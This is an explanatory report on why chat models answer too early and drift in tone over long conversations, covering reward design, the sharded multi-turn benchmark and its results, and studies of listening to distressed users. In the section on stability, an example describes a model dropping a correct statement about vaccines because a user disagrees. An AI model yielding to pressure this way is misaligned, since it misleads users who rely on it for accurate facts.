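# Single-turn training and the qualities of a whole conversation: why language models finish too early and drift in tone

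## What belongs to a reply and what belongs to a conversation

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model (a program that continues text piece by piece) that developers have trained further to answer messages from a user. People hold long conversations with chat models, but much of the training works on one reply at a time. The model answers a request, and a person or another program grades the answer. This is enough for many purposes, such as translation, where a reply can be correct regardless of what came before it. Other qualities, such as keeping an even tone or letting someone finish explaining a problem before proposing a fix, exist only over a stretch of conversation. People often complain that chat models finish too early and that their manner drifts as the conversation grows, and both complaints concern qualities of this kind. People use "single-turn" to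 mean at least three different things, and whether single-turn training explains either complaint depends on which meaning is intended.

In this report, a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A trajectory is the whole conversation, from the first message to the last reply.

### One growing transcript

Before each reply, a chat model reads the whole conversation so far as one long text, because it keeps no running memory of it. A small program called the chat template assembles that text. Lambert (2026) explains the format in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models. The template gives standing instructions the role "system", the person's messages the role "user", and the model's messages the role "assistant". Special markers separate the messages, and the text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the natural continuation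 is a reply. Later turns are added to the same text.

Companies that sell access to models describe the same arrangement to programmers. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each request is independent and stateless, so a program that wants a conversation has to append every reply to the history and resend all of it. OpenAI can also store the history on its own servers, but it still bills all the earlier text as input each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a similar storage option, in beta. These services change who keeps the transcript, but the model still relies on it for all its information about the conversation.

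Anthropic's guide also mentions that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude; a programmer can invent them. The model receives its own past replies as text, in the same form as words that somebody else put there. Developers rely on this in training, because it lets them use any recorded conversation, whoever took part in it, as the history for a new reply.

### From text predictor to chat model

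Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of text. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

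Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with example exchanges. The model learns to predict the assistant's words, while the training software masks the user's words, leaving them out of the error it tries to reduce. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early recipe, needed roughly 10,000 such examples by Lambert's account. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

Preference tuning comes next. People, or increasingly other models, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their choices train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual formula turns the gap between two such numbers into the probability that a judge prefers the first reply:

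$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88% chance. In reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chat model directly from the comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer.

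Reinforcement learning developed around long sequences of decisions, where each action changes the situation the learner faces next. Standard RLHF leaves out this dependence. As Lambert describes it, the prompt comes from a dataset, and the reply ends the episode without influencing the next prompt.

### Three meanings of "single-turn"

A single-turn example contains one request, one reply and no earlier conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), reports that much early work on training and testing concentrated on isolated prompts of this sort. Such data contain no examples of a model continuing a conversation, where it would have to keep an earlier tone or honour an earlier promise.

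In last-turn training, developers take a recorded dialogue, keep everything up to the last user message fixed, and train only the final reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this the simplest way to turn dialogue into a single-turn problem, and note that the inventors of DPO applied it to a public set of Anthropic dialogues. The model trains on a history that somebody else wrote, whereas in real use the history contains the model's own earlier replies, with its own habits and mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift, meaning that the situations in training differ from the ones that the model's behaviour leads it into. Lambert describes a fuller variant, in which developers unroll a conversation of $N$ turns into $N$ examples and train one assistant reply in each. This covers the early and middle turns as well, but the histories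 still come from somebody else.

A next-turn reward scores one reply without considering what happens later in the conversation, though the grader may well read the entire history before scoring. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) use the term in *CollabLLM* for the standard practice in RLHF.

A method can have any one of these problems without the others. For instance, Wu and colleagues trained some versions of their model on conversations generated beforehand, but chose between replies by how simulated continuations turned out. Gao and colleagues had the model hold new conversations with a user simulator (a second language model that plays the user) and scored each conversation when it was over.

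| Training method | Examples include a history | The current model wrote its side of that history | The training signal counts later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on isolated questions and answers | no | – | no |
| Last-turn training on recorded dialogues | yes | no | no |
| Live conversations with a grade for each reply as it comes | yes | yes | no |
| Offline versions by Wu and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
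| Method of Gao and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |

The three faults have different remedies. Adding long recorded dialogues to the training data supplies histories, but it doesn't change who wrote them or where the grading stops. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found in a benchmark of 21 well-known models that fine-tuning and RLHF did not reliably improve multi-turn performance, although the benchmark results don't show which of the three faults is responsible.

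### Why isolated scores miss a steady tone

A trajectory-level property is a quality of a whole conversation that nobody can identify by judging each reply separately. A small example shows that such properties exist, so even a careful grader of individual replies would miss part of what makes a conversation good.

Suppose a user sends four messages, fixed in advance, and the model can answer each one formally (A) or casually (C) with the same content. The user is happy with either tone but dislikes switching between them, so AAAA and CCCC should both rank above ACAC and CACA.

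Now let a grader score each reply on its own and add up the scores. The grader may pick any numbers, and may even value formality differently at different points in the conversation. Write $a_i$ for the score of a formal reply at position $i$, and $c_i$ for a casual one. The totals are:

- AAAA: $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4$
- CCCC: $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4$
- ACAC: $a_1 + c_2 + a_3 + c_4$
- CACA: $c_1 + a_2 + c_3 + a_4$

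The totals for AAAA and CCCC together include each of the eight scores exactly once, and so do the totals for ACAC and CACA. The two sums are therefore equal. Ranking both steady conversations above both mixed ones would require the steady pair to have the larger sum, so no choice of scores produces the right ranking.

If every formal reply scores 3 and every casual one scores 2, AAAA gets 12, CCCC gets 8, and both mixed conversations get 10. The grader therefore ranks constant switching above steady casual speech, and it ranks AAAA first only because formal replies score higher. Averaging the scores doesn't fix this, and neither does judging a conversation by its worst reply, since the lowest of the eight scores appears in one steady conversation and one mixed one.

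Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make a related argument about reinforcement learning in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action and not on the path that led there, and found that some tasks can't be conveyed this way. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the learner's position. Any direction is fine, but no Markov reward ranks the four constant policies strictly above all the rest. Another task has two states and two actions, and the learner must use each action in exactly one state. Every reward that makes both correct policies optimal also makes both incorrect ones optimal, by much the same arithmetic as with AAAA and ACAC.

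These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small environments, and nearly every environment had some tasks with no Markov reward. A follow-up, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a reward to exist in three classes of task.

### What a grader can see by looking back

The proof applies only to a grader that scores each reply in isolation. A grader that also sees the history can give each reply a penalty of 1 if its tone differs from the tone of the reply before. AAAA and CCCC then score 0, while ACAC and CACA score −3, which is the correct ranking. This doesn't contradict Abel and colleagues, because their theorem doesn't cover rewards that depend on history. The result depends on how "state" is defined. Gao and colleagues define it as the entire transcript so far, and under that definition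 a break in tone is a fact about the current state and the newest reply.

Reply-by-reply grading can therefore teach a steady manner, provided the grader reads far enough back in the conversation and reads it well. But Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn general history-based rewards, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) presents an automatic grader of this backward-looking kind. The program scores each turn using only that turn and earlier ones, partly to catch replies that look fine alone but conflict with what came before. A language model breaks each turn into simple statements, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism". The program stores these in a graph with their turn numbers and compares new statements with old ones. Reversed claims and changed figures lower the score, but a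 filter exempts legitimate revisions. The system tracks facts and topics, not tone, but a grader of tone could work the same way.

A backward-looking property is one that a grader can judge as soon as the reply is written, given the conversation so far. Keeping a steady register is one example. Another is not opening every reply with the same sympathetic phrase. "That sounds really hard" is a decent sentence, and a grader needs the transcript to see that the model is using it for the sixth time.

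### What only the rest of the conversation shows

Graders cannot judge other qualities from a single reply, even if they know the full conversation history. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue that when a chatbot lacks some detail and can either answer now or ask for it, a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds to the question and how the chatbot uses that response. Their second example is a seller whose steep opening price may look like a mistake but may be part of a strategy that succeeds. For these reasons, they collect preferences between whole conversations.

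Wu and colleagues define a reward for each reply that depends on the full conversation history, and point out that a high total reward does not guarantee a good conversation. For example, someone who wants help with an article may receive an introduction and then a list of conclusions, which are each helpful when they arrive but do not fit together. Asking about the tone of the conclusion might have helped more, but it would have seemed less helpful at the time because it adds no text to the article.

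Patience and a well-timed question are forward-looking properties, meaning that their value appears only later. The grader in the AAAA example lacked the right form of score, but for forward-looking properties reinforcement learning already has one, called the Q-value. It is a single number for a single reply, the expected final reward if the model gives that reply in that situation and then continues as it normally would. The Q-value can't be read from the transcript because it depends on how people respond and on what the model does afterwards. A good question, for example, helps little if the model ignores the answer. Somebody therefore has to observe, simulate or forecast continuations to estimate it.

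How much the quality of single replies differs from the quality of a whole conversation seems to depend on which quality is measured. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports a wide gap in sales dialogue. The evaluation cut 21 exemplary conversations at a total of 50 points and judged the AI's next message at each. The AI won 19 comparisons, lost 19 and tied 12. It scored higher on empathy (3.86 against 2.88) and relevance (4.48 against 4.00), but lower on naturalness. It still failed over whole conversations, which the paper attributes to when and how often the AI acted. In healthcare, *All Required, In Order* (2026) similarly argues that success on individual turns rarely adds up to a clinical encounter that meets its requirements, although that claim rests on a reading of earlier studies.

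There is contrary evidence. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored mental-health conversations for risk, first as wholes and then one exchange at a time, with each reply paired only with the message before it. The average of the exchange scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. A plausible reason is that dangerous advice is usually dangerous wherever it appears. The paper acknowledges that its exchange scores cannot capture how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply. Scoring exchanges separately would probably work less well for timing than it did for risk.

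### Register, presence and completion bias

The following working definitions of three terms do not come from an established standard. Measuring each term requires observable behaviour as a proxy.

Register is the level of formality, warmth and manner of speech suited to a situation. It is stable if it changes only when something in the conversation gives a reason. Researchers can approximate register by tracking sentence length, contractions, emoji, headings and bullet points, or the output of a formality classifier at each turn, then check whether jumps coincide with anything the user did. Measured shifts in a model's manner or self-presentation as a conversation gets longer are called persona drift.

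Sustained presence is attention, over many turns, to what a person has said and needs, without hurrying to solve the problem or end the conversation. "Attention" here describes the replies and implies nothing about an inner life. Presence can be measured indirectly, for example by how often a reply takes up a detail from several turns back, at which turn the first unrequested advice appears, and how often the model winds the conversation down while the person is still talking. Judging presence requires both earlier and later turns. A reader can see a dropped detail in the transcript at once, but needs the later turns to tell whether holding back advice at turn three was patient or useless.

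Completion bias is the tendency to treat every reply as the last chance to finish the job, by answering in full, solving or wrapping up too soon. A full answer isn't premature if the user has already supplied what it requires, so someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol should get it immediately. One can measure the bias by comparing the turn of the first full answer with the turn at which the user has supplied the necessary details, or by counting how often the model guesses at a missing detail it could have asked for. Tests that reveal a task piece by piece find such premature answers.

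All of these stand-ins can be gamed or simply misread. Counting questions rewards a model that asks one in every reply. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they only instructed a model to be more proactive. It sometimes asked for clarification it did not need, and the conversation got worse.

### Stability is not sameness

People adapt their speech to one another. They simplify for a child and loosen up with a friend, and over a conversation two speakers settle on shared names for things, which psychologists call conceptual pacts. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a conceptual framework for judging whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time, allows for such adaptation in its criterion for stable style, which is that the register should hold unless the context or the user calls for a change. Natangelo offers no thresholds or test protocol, so people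 can debate this standard but can't use it as a measurement.

Natangelo also wants the system to signal explicitly when it changes tone. That seems too strict, because a considerate person who hears bad news becomes gentler without announcing it, and an announcement would spoil the effect. The requirement makes more sense for factual claims, which Natangelo treats alongside style. In one of the framework's examples, a model states at turn 5 that vaccines do not cause autism, then backs away from the claim at turn 8 because the user disagrees, without any new evidence. Adopting a user's mistaken belief is a failure, unlike the ordinary courtesy of matching their manner, and a grader that rewards "adapting to the user" without separating the two will encourage both.

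This complicates the toy example, in which the user's messages were fixed and had no bearing on tone. Suppose someone jokes for three turns about moving house, then mentions that the move follows a parent's death. CCCA is now better than CCCC, and a flat penalty for every switch would penalize the model's best reply. A usable grader of register has to read the user's messages as closely as the model's and decide whether each change of tone had a cause.

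## Early answers when a task is revealed piece by piece

Completion bias is easiest to measure on tasks where answers are clearly right or wrong and the user supplies the necessary details over several messages. A model that answers before it has those details must guess, so researchers can record when it guessed and whether it recovered. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, built such a test from existing single-turn benchmarks and ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, according to Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

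### Cutting an instruction into shards

One of the benchmark questions is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours.

Laban and colleagues split this into five "shards" that carry one piece of information each:

1. the question of how long until Jay is ready
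2. the snowball fight with his sister
3. the rate of 20 an hour
4. the target of 60
5. the melting

Suppose a model hears them in that order and answers after the fourth. It divides 60 by 20 and gets 3 hours, which is reasonable given what it knows, and wrong. When the fifth shard arrives, the model could start again from all the facts and get 5. Or it could patch its old answer: 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, so the total is 4.2. That is wrong too, because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours. (Repeating the patch forever does converge on 5, but a model that patches once will stop at 4.2.)

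The first shard always states the overall goal. The others must make sense in any order, and the full set must contain everything in the original instruction. A language model drafts the shards, and the researchers discard any instruction that yields fewer than three. They then run the original instruction ten times, the joined shards ten times, and a shuffled version ten times. They keep an instruction only if both sharded versions score at least 80% of the original's score, and two of the researchers review each one by hand.

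These checks matter because careless splitting can make a task harder or easier. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adapts the method to questions that require a chain of facts, and reports that the sharding model could leak an intermediate answer into a shard.

### The simulated user

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user in most of the tasks. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best, and rewords it, revealing at most one shard per message. A model that asks about melting should therefore get the melting shard next. The simulated user is prompted to be lazy and brief, and to give an unhelpful reply such as "I don't know" when a question is vague or irrelevant.

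The tested model gets no warning that the user will reveal the task gradually. After each reply, another program checks whether the reply contains a full answer or something else, such as a clarifying question, a general discussion, or several answers that depend on different assumptions. It grades every full answer, and the conversation ends at the first correct one or when the shards run out.

This scoring favours the long conversation, because a model can make several attempts there but only one in a single-turn test. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulator or the grading programs hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of cases.

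The main experiment compares three conditions:

- **FULL**: the user sends the original instruction in one message.
- **CONCAT**: the user sends all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **SHARDED**: the user reveals the shards over several turns.

CONCAT is the control for rewording. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the new wording can't be the main problem.

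### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can go differently each time. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model and condition, and scored each run from 0 to 100. For scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ on one instruction, with $N = 10$, they define

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = Q_{90}(S), \qquad U = Q_{90}(S) - Q_{10}(S)$$

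where $Q_{90}$ and $Q_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. $P$ is average performance. $A$, which they call aptitude, is roughly how well the model does when things go well. $U$ is unreliability, the distance between its good runs and its bad ones. They then average each measure over all the instructions.

The same fall in $P$ can come from very different behaviour. A model that always solves nine of ten instructions and never solves the tenth has $P = 90$. Its $P$ could drop to 60 because it now always solves six and never solves the other four, which gives $A = 60$ and $U = 0$. It could also drop to 60 because the model can still solve the original nine but does so unreliably, about two times in three for each, which gives $A = 90$ and $U = 90$.

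Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A model that solves an instruction seven times in ten scores 100 on both, and so does one that solves it three times in ten, so high aptitude on such tasks means only that the model sometimes succeeds.

### How much the models lost

The six tasks cover programming and ordinary writing, with 90 to 120 instructions each. The average scores of GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models in the study, show the typical pattern.

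| Task | What the model has to produce | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math | the answer to a school problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | a summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

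All 15 models did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. The average relative drop from FULL to SHARDED was 39%, equivalent to a score falling from 90 to 55. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the loss, although it hurt the smallest models somewhat more.

Aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th and 10th percentile scores were 83 and 70 with the full instruction, and 71 and 20 with the sharded one. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones in the single-turn conditions, but that advantage mostly disappeared in the sharded condition.

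Extra reasoning didn't help much. The two models in the study that write out long reasoning before they reply, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their FULL performance, about the same as the rest. Removing randomness didn't help much either. At temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its likeliest next word, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in FULL, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in SHARDED, even with the simulated user at zero as well. Small differences remain at temperature zero, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

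Revealing one shard per message may be unnaturally slow, so Laban and colleagues also divided the same tasks into anywhere from one to eight parts. Two parts were enough to cause most of the decline, with GPT-4o's unreliability rising from 19 to 49. But they chose complex instructions for this experiment, and simpler ones might show a gentler decline.

The study compares ways of presenting a task to finished models, not ways of training them. The developers of these 15 models used different data and rewards, and nobody in the study trained the same model with and without multi-turn conversations. So the 39% drop alone doesn't show that single-turn data is the cause. Rewards based only on the next reply could also explain it, as could a lack of practice at continuing from the model's own mistakes. Some of the drop may also occur because revising a guess is harder than answering once with all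 the facts.

### What happens after an early answer

On four of the six tasks, models usually attempted a full answer at the first turn. In Data-to-text and Summary, the test requires a new answer at every turn, so this isn't evidence of bias. In Database and Actions, models were free to ask or wait but mostly answered right away.

Laban and colleagues sorted Code and Math conversations into five groups by how far into the conversation the first full answer appeared. Only these two tasks had enough variation in timing to analyze. Average performance was 30.9 when the answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Every model did better in the last group than in the first, though the rise wasn't always steady. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 66.4 in the fourth group and 50.2 in the last.

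This is the clearest measurement of completion bias and the harm it does, but it probably overstates the harm. The researchers observed when models answered but didn't control it, so the early answers may have come disproportionately from harder problems. The grouping may also inflate the result. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is correct, so if "the last fifth" refers to the turns that took place, a correct first answer always lands in the last group.

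One of the recorded conversations shows how an early guess can do harm. The user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries and gives no other details. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a "Hazelnut Tiramisu Pastry Strip", and starts estimating. Over the next turns the user explains that there are 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. The model labels the real pastries types E and F, after the four it invented, and spends part of a later reply updating the croissant. By the end it has correctly worked out 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but it never adds them up, and its last answer is 45,000 instead of 85,000.

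The broader data also suggest that old guesses survive in later answers. In the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with each new attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers to the same task. Correct answers were longer too. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL, and correct database queries averaged 129 and 113.

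Models also neglected the middle of the conversation, as shown in the Summary task, where the user supplies new documents at each turn and the model has to cite them. In summaries written at turn eight, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from turn one, but only 8% each to those from turns two and three.

Longer replies were associated with worse results on five of the six tasks. When the researchers sorted each model's ten runs of an instruction by average reply length, the shortest fifth scored 55.3 on Code and the longest fifth scored 42.5. The exception was Actions, where the shortest replies did worst. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later mistakes for the user's requests. But the confusion could also come first and make the model write more.

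### Repeating what the user said

If models simply lose track of earlier messages, reminders should fix the problem. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder on the Code, Database, Actions and Math tasks. In RECAP, the conversation runs as in SHARDED, and then the user sends one last message to say the earlier solutions were wrong, list everything again, and ask for another try. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier shards in every new message.

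| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

RECAP closes about half the gap between SHARDED and FULL, and SNOWBALL closes less of it. RECAP is also unrealistic, because in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

The most informative comparison here is between RECAP and CONCAT. In both, the final message contains the whole task, so missing information can't explain why GPT-4o scores 76.6 in RECAP and 90.9 in CONCAT. The main difference is that in RECAP the final message follows a conversation full of failed attempts. The presence of that conversation seems to lower the score, which fits a wider tendency of models to rely too heavily on their own earlier reasoning.

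Warning the model that information might arrive in pieces made little difference. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the details at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Scores on the Code task rose by almost 7 points, but scores on the Actions task fell by 6.

They advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they've told it, then take the result to a new chat. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) automate something similar in *MT-OSC*, using a helper program that condenses the chat history in the background and keeps what seems essential. It removed up to 72% of the text in ten-turn dialogues and narrowed the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance across 13 models.

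### Is the user unclear?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the measurements but reject the diagnosis. They think the models are perfectly able to do the tasks, and fail because they misread what the user means. They split the chance of a reply $R$, given the conversation so far $C$, into two factors, and sum over the user's possible intentions $I$:

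$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is how well the model carries out a known intention, and the second is how well it works out that intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that models fail at the second because people write in fragments and leave things out, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. A bigger model only gets better at guessing what the average user wants.

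If this account is right, rewriting the conversation as one clear request should help a lot, and a better memory should help very little. To test the first prediction, Liu and colleagues put a "mediator" between the user and the assistant. This language model reads the transcript and writes out a complete request for the assistant to answer. It follows rules that another model derived from a few pairs of failed and successful inputs.

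| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The FULL average for GPT-5.2 looks slightly off, since its four task scores average 91.1. This doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Both predictions held up. The mediator recovered more than 20 points for each model. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts and retrieves them when they seem relevant, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and a plain summary raised it to 54.7.

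But the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the assistant's earlier replies from the assistant's context. One of the distilled rules is to gather details only from the user's messages and to ignore the AI's responses and speculative examples. The improvement is therefore just as consistent with the view that models rely too much on their own earlier guesses.

The CONCAT result is a bigger problem for the strong form of the theory, which holds that the user leaves out information no model could recover. In CONCAT, models received the same shards in a single message and scored 95.1% as well as they did on the original instruction. A SHARDED conversation contains all the same facts by the time it ends. The user's meaning is unclear partway through, but a model can deal with that by asking or waiting.

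Liu and colleagues make a better point when they describe giving an early provisional answer, rather than waiting, as a rational strategy for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. If they are right, those rewards may be a source of completion bias, and the two explanations are largely compatible. However, they didn't test this by changing the rewards.

### Or is it the turns themselves?

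Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS-Bench*, suspect that the multi-turn format itself lowers accuracy. Their benchmark uses live sports commentary, and its conversations average about 33 turns. In one experiment, they gave models the same play-by-play records either as one long text or spread over 20 turns. If they are right, accuracy should be lower in the 20-turn version.

The score fell for 13 of the 19 models with published results. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 81.4 to 63.3, and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting dropped from 42.2 to 30.3. The other six models improved slightly, and the median change was a loss of less than 2 points. So the format matters for some models, occasionally by a lot, but the typical effect is far smaller than the one in SHARDED.

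Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which allows a rough direct comparison. It scored 91.9 with the single text and 91.8 over 20 turns, but lost about 35% when Laban and colleagues revealed instructions gradually.

Yang and colleagues propose that the special markers between messages take up attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next word. More turns add more markers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, they found that attention to the key facts fell by a factor of 2.6 when the same content was spread over 20 turns instead of 1. They measured this in only one small model, and a change in attention doesn't prove that accuracy fell because of it. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher with 20 turns (37.6) than with 1 (35.6).

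The theory also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o became much less reliable in conversations of only two turns, which add very few markers. Tasks that divide neatly are another problem for the theory. Laban and colleagues tried a seventh task, translating a German document that arrives two sentences at a time, and neither of the two models they tested got noticeably worse. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas one new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Smaller steps can even help. In *MARS-Bench*, GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the score of a game rose from 5% when all the play came in one turn to 77% when it was spread over 20 turns.

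The evidence best supports Laban and colleagues' explanation that models commit to an answer too early and then stick to it. Unclear requests allow this to happen, and long transcripts probably make it worse for weaker models. A cleaner test would keep the conversation multi-turn and delete only the model's premature answers.

### Newer models

The 15 models date from spring 2025 or earlier. In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The gap was smaller on some tasks, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python, but still large on others. The real improvement in the average may be smaller, because the article describes the new figure as a comparison with CONCAT, while the original 39% was a comparison with FULL.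 Measured against CONCAT, the original drop would have been roughly 36%.

Liu and colleagues report less encouraging results. They put the shards in a more natural order than the original study did, but GPT-5.2 still lost almost half of its performance, more than GPT-4o-mini did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost about 20% on Code and 16% on Math, but 54% on both Database and Actions, the two tasks where the 2025 models tended to answer at once. The newer model may have learned to wait in some kinds of task and not in others, but we can't tell from the published scores because they don't include the timing of its answers.

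These retests cover models available by early 2026. The size of the gap on the original tasks is still unknown for the strongest models of December 2026.

A related problem appears in programming conversations where the first answer is correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks over eight turns of changing requirements. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, some behaviour that had worked earlier broke, and later turns rarely restored it. The first request was complete, so premature answering can't fully explain these failures. Models also have trouble changing one part of an old answer without breaking the rest.

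Training can close much of the original gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on replies that wait while the user is still supplying details, and trains its final answer to match what the same model produces when it gets the whole task at once. Accuracy on SHARDED rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. This counts against the claim by Liu and colleagues that better training alone can't solve the problem. It doesn't show what caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Still, the model learned to wait from examples of waiting, and the source of those examples made little difference, since accuracy reached 70.1% when the model generated its own.

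## Staying with a person in distress

In the sharded tasks, waiting helps because the missing facts change the answer. Waiting also helps when a person is in distress, because they may not yet be able to take in good advice. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) explains that acute stress narrows attention and leaves less working memory for new information. In crisis intervention and psychological first aid, the helper therefore first calms the person and builds rapport, then explores what has happened, and only after that offers information or a plan. Counsellors trained in motivational interviewing call the urge to skip ahead the "righting reflex". Anthropic's crisis protocol likewise describes helping people feel heard as critical to stabilising a crisis.

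This order leaves plenty of room for advice, but the same suggestion may be useful in the sixth reply and useless in the first.

### Counting how much a model listens

Fonseca and colleagues turned the clinical order into things that a judge can count in a transcript:

- premature problem-solving: replies that jump to solutions, advice or plans before exploring the person's situation
- rushing past emotion: replies that answer an emotional disclosure with a new question, solution or topic, without first acknowledging the feeling
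- talk-to-listen ratio: the model's words divided by the person's words
- reflection-to-question ratio: replies that reflect back what the person said, divided by replies that ask something

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 played seven caregivers who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and who had no family or friends to support them. The caregivers differed in personality, coping style, resilience and tendency to resist advice. Each caregiver talked to four models, for a total of 28 conversations with at most ten messages from each side. GPT-5.4 then judged the conversations.

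| Model | Premature problem-solving, per conversation | Rushing past emotion, per conversation | Talk-to-listen ratio | Average words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.79 | 276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.88 | 354 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.84 | 313 |
| Mistral Medium | 4.29 | 0 | 3.26 | 587 |

Fonseca and colleagues stress that all four models failed alike, which fits the length of the replies (89% ran past 160 words) better than it fits premature problem-solving. The averages for premature problem-solving correspond to 47 cases, 30 of them from Mistral Medium. Judging by the published counts, a typical conversation had about five replies, so Mistral Medium offered solutions too early in most of its replies, while Claude and DeepSeek did so less than once per conversation.

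The talk-to-listen ratio is hard to interpret because the study has no human counsellors working in writing, so nobody knows what ratio a good one would have. The ratio also depends on how much the other person writes. Dividing each model's average reply length by its ratio suggests that the simulated caregivers wrote roughly 150 to 190 words per message. Someone in shock may write much less, which would make the same replies look even more one-sided.

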